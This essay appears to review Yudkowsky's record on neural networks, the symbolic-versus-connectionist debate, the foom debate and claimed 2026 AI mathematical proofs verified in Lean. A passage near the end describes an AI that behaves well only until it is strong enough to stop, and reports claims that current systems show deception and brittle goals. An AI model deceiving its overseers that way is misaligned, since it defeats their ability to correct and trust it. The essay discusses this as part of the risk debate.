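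The Chinese journalist 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that Claude, Anthropic's neural language model, found the proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a small program can check every step against the rules of logic. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, puts the Lean version at 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines. If each line had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of hiding a mistake, the chance that all of them were sound would be less than 0.1%. A checker removes that worry, so people only have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what mathematicians intend.

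Lean had the same job in OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, by the Italian company noze, some 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to put it into Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says Lean was also central to the rival project of mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

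The checker is most clearly useful when people cannot follow the proof. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the best answer to many problems. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. Aaronson was still fairly sure that the proof was right, and pointed to its Lean certificate.

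Search improved AlphaGo's moves, whereas logic here mainly checks what a neural model has produced. Without Lean, Claude's paper on VP ≠ VNP would contain the same ideas, and readers would have less reason to trust them. A checker can also help to find a proof by rejecting bad steps early, but a neural model still has to propose the steps. This division of work is what Yudkowsky's "The Nature of Logic" would suggest. These systems are consistent with his forecast that logic would not be the *source* of general intelligence, but they show that his scorn for joining logic to neural networks was misplaced.

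### The present case for symbolic components

Goel wrote around 2021 that all of connectionism's known successes were in narrow recognition and classification, and that harder reasoning might still require explicit knowledge and symbols. Neural models have since proved 47-year-old conjectures, which refutes that version of the argument.

A weaker version is still in use. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of purely neural AI, argued in 2025 that the leading language models had already become hybrids, because they did better on hard problems when they could write and run computer code. Code is symbolic, and a program that multiplies two long numbers gets the exact answer every time, so Marcus has a good point about reliability. But in such a system the neural model determines what to compute, writes the program and interprets the answer. The symbolic part only carries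 out the computation, which is a much smaller role than the early advocates of symbolic AI had hoped for.

Critics of neural networks also cite a survey of 475 people, mostly AI researchers, that the AAAI published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But the question was about scaling, and someone who doubts that bigger networks are enough may want a better learning method rather than hand-written rules. The survey also predates the mathematical results of 2026 by more than a year.

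Goel also argues that the design of a network is itself a form of prior knowledge. The Toronto researchers agreed in part. They chose their design because it builds in "strong and mostly correct assumptions" about images, such as that nearby pixels belong together. But these assumptions are few and apply to images in general, and nobody had to program in a description of a cat.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense, including such things as what a cat looks like, by having people enter it by hand as statements in formal logic. Lenat's earlier program, Eurisko, had discovered new rules of thumb for a while and then stopped finding them. He concluded that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that a program with enough hand-entered knowledge could read and learn the rest for itself.

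Robin Hanson defended this plan in "I Heart CYC", a December 2008 post written during the foom debate. He thought it was reasonable to conclude, as Lenat had, that researchers overrated architecture and that AI mostly lacked content. Yudkowsky had no hope for Cyc. He thought its statements were like human(Socrates), labels that meant something only to the programmer.

According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc, the system contained about 30 million statements and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work to build, or nearly $7 a statement. Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold it to businesses and government agencies, but Cyc never became able to learn on its own by reading. Lenat died in 2023. In one of his last papers, written with Marcus, he proposed combining Cyc with language models so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses.

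Cyc's failure is better evidence against its approach than the early failures of neural networks were against theirs. Cyc had steady funding for four decades, and its computers became vastly faster, yet its supporters could not point to anything like the steep improvement neural networks made on ImageNet. By the 2020s, slow computers could not plausibly explain its results. But Cyc is only one project, and a different logical design might have done better.

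### Two readings for the foom debate

Both sides of the foom debate can claim deep learning as support. Yudkowsky's defenders point out how simple and general the winning methods are. A few dozen lines of code can describe the core of a modern network, and closely related networks took over from specialised methods in image recognition, translation, Go and much of mathematics. Hanson had expected more piecemeal progress. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argues that a few key insights rarely make a tool effective, and that it also takes "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

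Hanson's defenders reply that the simple methods worked only with huge amounts of data and computing power. In 2016, Google trained a single English-to-French translation model on 96 graphics processors for about nine days. This fits badly with the idea that a small team in a basement, using the computers of 2008, could have a deep new insight that lets one AI overtake the world. Hanson was also right that content matters, although the content that mattered was raw text and pictures rather than Cyc's hand-written statements.

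The Toronto paper's prologue credits a "powerful general-purpose learning procedure" that replaced the programmer, which sounds like Yudkowsky's view, but it also blames the earlier disappointments on too little data and computing power, which sounds like Hanson's. The team also measured the effect of some of its smaller tricks. Two of them, a way of balancing the activity of neighbouring units and a way of pooling their outputs, cut the error rate by 1.2 and 0.3 percentage points, compared with a lead of 10.9 points over the runner-up. The comparison is rough, because the team tested the tricks on an earlier year's data and did not measure the effect of everything it added. Even so, small insights of that kind cannot account for most of the lead.

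The more important question for the foom debate is whether the first team with a better method can keep its lead. On 16 November 2008, the day before Yudkowsky's post, Hanson listed the factors that decide this. He wrote that a leader gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far ahead when competitors can learn what the leader is doing. Both factors applied strongly to deep learning. The Toronto network depended on a few big choices and beat everyone in 2012. But its makers published the method and their code for graphics processors, and within two years almost all their competitors were using deep networks.

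The pattern continued in 2026, even though companies shared much less by then. According to 张, Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. Two companies having nearly equal systems is closer to what Hanson expected than to one AI leaving the rest of the world behind, though it does not rule out that an AI that improves itself could pull ahead later.

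## The dispute over whether Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks

In 2008 Yudkowsky mocked people who expected neural networks to produce intelligence at all. He now warns that an AI built with anything like current methods, which rely on neural networks, would kill everyone. Critics conclude that he misjudged the central technology of his own field. His defenders answer that he was attacking bad arguments, or that his reasons for thinking AI dangerous never depended on which method would work.

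### The record from 1998 to 2023

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, told a mailing list that "both paradigms are flat wrong". He rejected the symbolic view that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by high-level rules. He also rejected the connectionist view that nobody can program intelligence explicitly and that it has to emerge in a neural net. He said people would have to program thought "BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK". He envisioned a flexible upper level that could cope with contradictions and missing information, and would call on fast, rigid algorithms for jobs like arithmetic, much as a person uses a pocket calculator.

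Today's language models use ordinary code in roughly this way, but training produced their upper level, and Yudkowsky had said that training would not produce thought.

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" was also unfavourable to symbolic AI. A critic later noted that nobody seems to have built anything significant on it. In "The Outside the Box Box" (2007), he described neural networks as the stock answer from outsiders who want a brilliant new idea for AI. The idea had been around for three decades, he wrote, and "Still no general intelligence." In that jibe he treated a long record of failure as a reason for doubt, the inference he disowned a year later.

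In the comments on the 2008 post, Yudkowsky told the commenter who signed as Marvin Minsky that he was "no fan of neurons". In a follow-up essay, "Failure by Analogy", he attacked the comparison between neural networks and the brain. He wrote that a network trained with backpropagation resembles biology about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim", and asked why people compared it with a human brain rather than an earthworm's. He suggested that brains may work well because of the long natural selection behind their design, and that this may have nothing to do with their being made of neurons.

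His 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" raised a different objection, about safety. He counted neural networks among the techniques that had grown more powerful over decades, but complained that their users cannot tell how a network reaches its decisions. His plan for a safe AI required a program that could improve itself repeatedly while keeping exactly the same goal. He wrote that the nightmare would be a stock of mature techniques that together yield a dangerous AI, but cannot yield a safe one unless researchers redo decades of work. This warning makes sense only if neural networks might contribute to a powerful AI.

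Yudkowsky calls neural networks opaque in the chapter but more analysable than a logical database in the November post. Both claims can be true, because the mathematics of training can be clear while the reasons for a trained network's answers remain obscure.

Another 2008 essay by Yudkowsky is strong evidence that he didn't think neural networks were useless. In it, he pointed out that a unit with the S-shaped output σ can carry out exact Bayesian reasoning. Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 4, and the patient tests positive on two tests. The first positive result is 6 times as likely in people who have the disease as in people who don't, and the second is 2 times as likely. If the tests err independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds to ¼ × 6 × 2 = 3, a probability of 75%. A unit with the constant b = log ¼ and the weights log 6 and log 2 gives the same answer, because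 its sum is log 3 when both inputs are 1, and σ(log 3) = 0.75. Yudkowsky guessed that this was one reason such units often worked so well.

In late 2021, Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. But GPT-3 did not persuade him that anyone could reach human-level performance by enlarging the same design to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights and training it on 10¹³ samples. He said he had specific ideas for building AGI that went beyond "Stack More Layers", but did not reveal them. He also suspected that gradient descent without much general intelligence would stop short of the abilities of even a "village idiot". Ngo asked whether he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 what AI would be able to do before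 AGI, and Yudkowsky could not think of anything in particular.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought stacking transformer layers would lead, and when asked, he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. In a TED talk that year, his "wild guess" was that AI would surpass humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". Since that range includes zero, he no longer ruled out that existing methods were enough.

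### Bad arguments or bad prospects

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, collected several of the remarks from 2007 and 2008 and thought that someone who expected neural networks to succeed could not plausibly have written them. He believed Yudkowsky was mocking the hopes for neural networks as well as the poor reasoning behind them. The comment about neurons supports Turner's view because it expresses a general dislike and does not answer any particular argument.

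A defender replied that people often judge the predictions of a simplified version of Yudkowsky. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky tells readers to look at technical details rather than camps, and describes the twenty-neuron robot with enthusiasm. Getting from the networks of 2007 to today's also took further inventions.

Turner answered that the hand-designed robot fitted Yudkowsky's preference for systems that people understand in detail. Turner also said that nobody had claimed the old networks were already AGI. Enthusiasts had backed neural networks as a direction for research, and that direction succeeded. The defender eventually accepted that this counts against Yudkowsky's "research taste" about what will work, though not necessarily about what people can make safe. This conclusion is fair, since the quotations are about the first question far more often than the second.

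The defender also suggested that Yudkowsky would have kept quiet if he had seen how promising neural networks were, for fear of helping people build them. This is plausible, since he told Ngo that voicing a correct theory about AGI would be "a disservice to Earth". But Turner pointed out that a person with that worry could have said nothing about neural networks instead of ridiculing them. Or he could have published a hash, a short code computed from the text of a secret prediction, to prove later that he had written it. Turner added that if such a proof would have raised Yudkowsky's standing, its absence must lower it. The logic is sound, but the effect is small if even good forecasters rarely publish hashes.

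Jacob Cannell, who counts himself among the connectionists, objected to the defence that Yudkowsky only thought other methods would be safer. He wrote that this does not help much "if no other paradigms ever had a chance". Cannell changed his own mind between about 2010 and 2014, when he realised that gradient descent, with a few simple tricks, roughly approximates Bayesian inference, and that it finds good solutions, rather than getting stuck in worse ones, when a network has more weights than it needs. Nobody has shown that the other methods never had a chance, but Yudkowsky's preference for them offered no protection unless somebody could make one work in time.

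The writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, gives a more sympathetic account. He says Yudkowsky always accepted that neural networks could work and objected mainly that they would be extremely hard to make safe. In Branwen's view, Yudkowsky was wrong about timing, as were he himself and almost everyone else. In 2008 even the most enthusiastic laboratories had little to show beyond winning contests on handwritten digits. Branwen's one exception is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but he thinks even Legg was right partly for the wrong reasons, because Legg put great faith in discoveries from neuroscience that the leading systems barely used.

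A reader objected that Geoffrey Hinton had shown something promising in a 2007 lecture at Google. Hinton's network compressed an image of a handwritten character through smaller and smaller layers, down to a few dozen units, and then expanded it again. It was trained to reproduce the original image, so it could learn from huge numbers of unlabelled examples. A small second network then learned from labelled examples to identify characters from the activity of the middle units. In hindsight the use of unlabelled data looks important, but the network still handled only handwriting, and Branwen's description of the mood in 2008 seems right.

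Timing is a weaker excuse for the later remarks. By 2021, Amodei and Branwen had both concluded that larger networks kept getting better, and Yudkowsky had seen GPT-3. The error he conceded to Fridman was about how far one method could go, and well-informed people already disagreed with him when he made it.

### The exchange of 2025–2026

The dispute resumed in the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an appeal for $6 million by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. A forum member called Yarrow quoted Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Collier writes that the design and training of AI systems have changed completely since 2008, yet "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". Collier credits Yudkowsky with admitting his mistake about neural networks, but argues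 that the change in AI systems might matter because the most advanced ones learn from human writing and therefore absorb human values and ways of thinking.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who said he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority, replied that symbolic AI versus deep learning "was never a crux", meaning a point on which the conclusion depends. Sabien said that any system able to end wars or greatly extend human life would be very hard to make safe, however people built it. He added that deep learning makes the problem worse because developers grow such systems without understanding them. He also said that the book's online supplement had answered at length Collier's point about human writing.

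Sabien also recalled that Yudkowsky usually offered his opinions about methods with "a sort of casual shrug". That may be true in conversation, but his writing was more emphatic. He called two research traditions "flat wrong" and said that GOFAI would fail on a computer as big as the moon.

Yarrow also claimed that around 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky still thought symbolic AI more likely than deep learning to lead to AGI. Another commenter said this was made up and quoted the passage about the moon-sized computer. Yarrow insisted that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group that deep learning was not the royal road to AGI, and speculated that Yudkowsky might have distinguished symbolic AI from GOFAI or changed his mind after 2008.

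On 18 January 2026, after finding the old Facebook comments, Yarrow added corrections. Yarrow wrote that the account had misremembered "some important details" of exchanges with Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger from about 2016 to 2018, and that readers should treat it as unreliable memory. Yarrow also struck out the story in comments elsewhere on the forum.

Without that memory, there is little evidence that Yudkowsky favoured symbolic AI, and his writings from 1998, 2002 and 2008 all contradict the claim. But the moon-sized computer doesn't show that he expected deep learning to succeed. As another commenter pointed out, there is a vast range of methods between GOFAI and deep learning, including evolutionary methods and programs that reason with probabilities. His doubts about neural networks are also well documented in sources other than Facebook comments.

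### Whether the danger depends on the method

Sabien's reply rests on the claim that it is easier "by many orders of magnitude" to create a highly capable AI that does not care about human flourishing than one that does. If this holds for every method of building AI, guessing the wrong method does not change the danger.

A count of possible systems does not give a probability, because the probability also depends on the training method. Suppose only 10 of a million possible sets of goals are safe. If training is equally likely to produce each set, the chance of a safe one is 1 in 100,000. If training is a million times more likely to produce any given safe set than any given unsafe one, the chance is about 91%. In the ImageNet result, almost every setting of the Toronto network's 60 million weights would have sorted photographs badly, but training still produced a good one.

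Cannell drew a more direct lesson from deep learning, using an argument from the researcher Katja Grace. Bill Hibbard had proposed having an AI learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then giving it the goal of producing more of what it recognised. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent AI might end up making tiny smiling faces. Cannell replied that deep networks now learn what faces look like with great accuracy, not just crude imitations of them, so they might learn human values accurately too.

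This helps with part of the problem. A network that cannot tell happiness from a smiley cannot have happiness as its goal, and deep learning makes such ignorance much less likely. But a system can understand human values perfectly and still pursue something else. Another commenter described the worst case, in which an AI behaves well only because good behaviour serves its other aims, until it is strong enough to stop. Training that rewards behaviour alone would reward that AI as much as a trustworthy one, so the method's ability to find rare solutions would not help.

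How often this happens depends on the training method, and MIRI's own position reflects that. The book's central claim covers superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". Sabien allows that some designs might make reliable safety possible, and he says that deep learning makes the problem harder. If the method affects the danger, evidence that deep learning lowers it has to count as well as evidence that deep learning raises it.

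Yarrow goes too far in the other direction by suggesting that no general argument could convince anyone. It would be reckless to build something much more capable than people, by any method, without knowing what it will try to do. That supports caution but not near-certainty that everyone will die, because, as another critic told Sabien, an unsafe AI might bargain with people or have no aims of its own. To rule out those outcomes, MIRI needs evidence about the systems people actually build. Sabien offered some, saying that current systems show the deception and brittle goals MIRI had predicted for years. This is a better argument than saying the method is irrelevant.

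### What the wrong forecast costs him

Sabien compares Yudkowsky's position to watching Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Nobody can reliably predict its moves in the middle of a game, but everyone knows it will win. The logic is sound, since a person can be sure of an ending without knowing the steps. But people are confident about Stockfish because it has beaten many opponents. Superintelligence has no such record, so confidence about it has to come from the argument.

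Yudkowsky's record matters mainly to readers who defer to him instead of judging the argument themselves. How much his mistake should lower their trust depends on how many good judges also made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out 50% confident that Yudkowsky is a good judge of AI methods. If 80% of good judges and 95% of poor ones dismissed neural networks in 2008, learning that he did too lowers the reader's confidence only to 46%. If 40% of good judges and 80% of poor ones still underestimated neural networks after GPT-3, learning of his doubts in 2021 lowers it further, to 30%. On these numbers, the 2021 remarks reduce confidence in him much more than the 2008 post that people usually quote.

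Skill at picking methods is also different from skill at judging risk. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* is more relevant to judging risk, because it concerns how confident he should have been about danger. Its author later restated the main claim, that very high confidence in a fast take-off, the scenario of the foom debate, was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s. The arguments had significant gaps, and their proponents had not yet dealt with many possible objections.

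Branwen replied that Yudkowsky had been almost alone in taking the danger seriously in the 1990s, and that the field has since moved a long way towards his view. Yudkowsky deserves credit for this, but it does not show that his estimates were well calibrated. A critic gave the example of someone who, in 2020, puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invades Ukraine, other people raise their estimates, but these stay much closer to zero. The person who gave the early warning was right about the direction but may still have been far too confident.

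Collier's charge that Yudkowsky and Soares are "persistently unable to update their priors" is too sweeping. In December 1998, Yudkowsky argued in an exchange with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that it would be good to let a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom answered that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally, and Yudkowsky later made this point a foundation of his own case that AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky has also admitted that he was wrong about transformers. But Yarrow looked for a public explanation of when and why Yudkowsky changed his mind about deep learning, asked other people, and found none.
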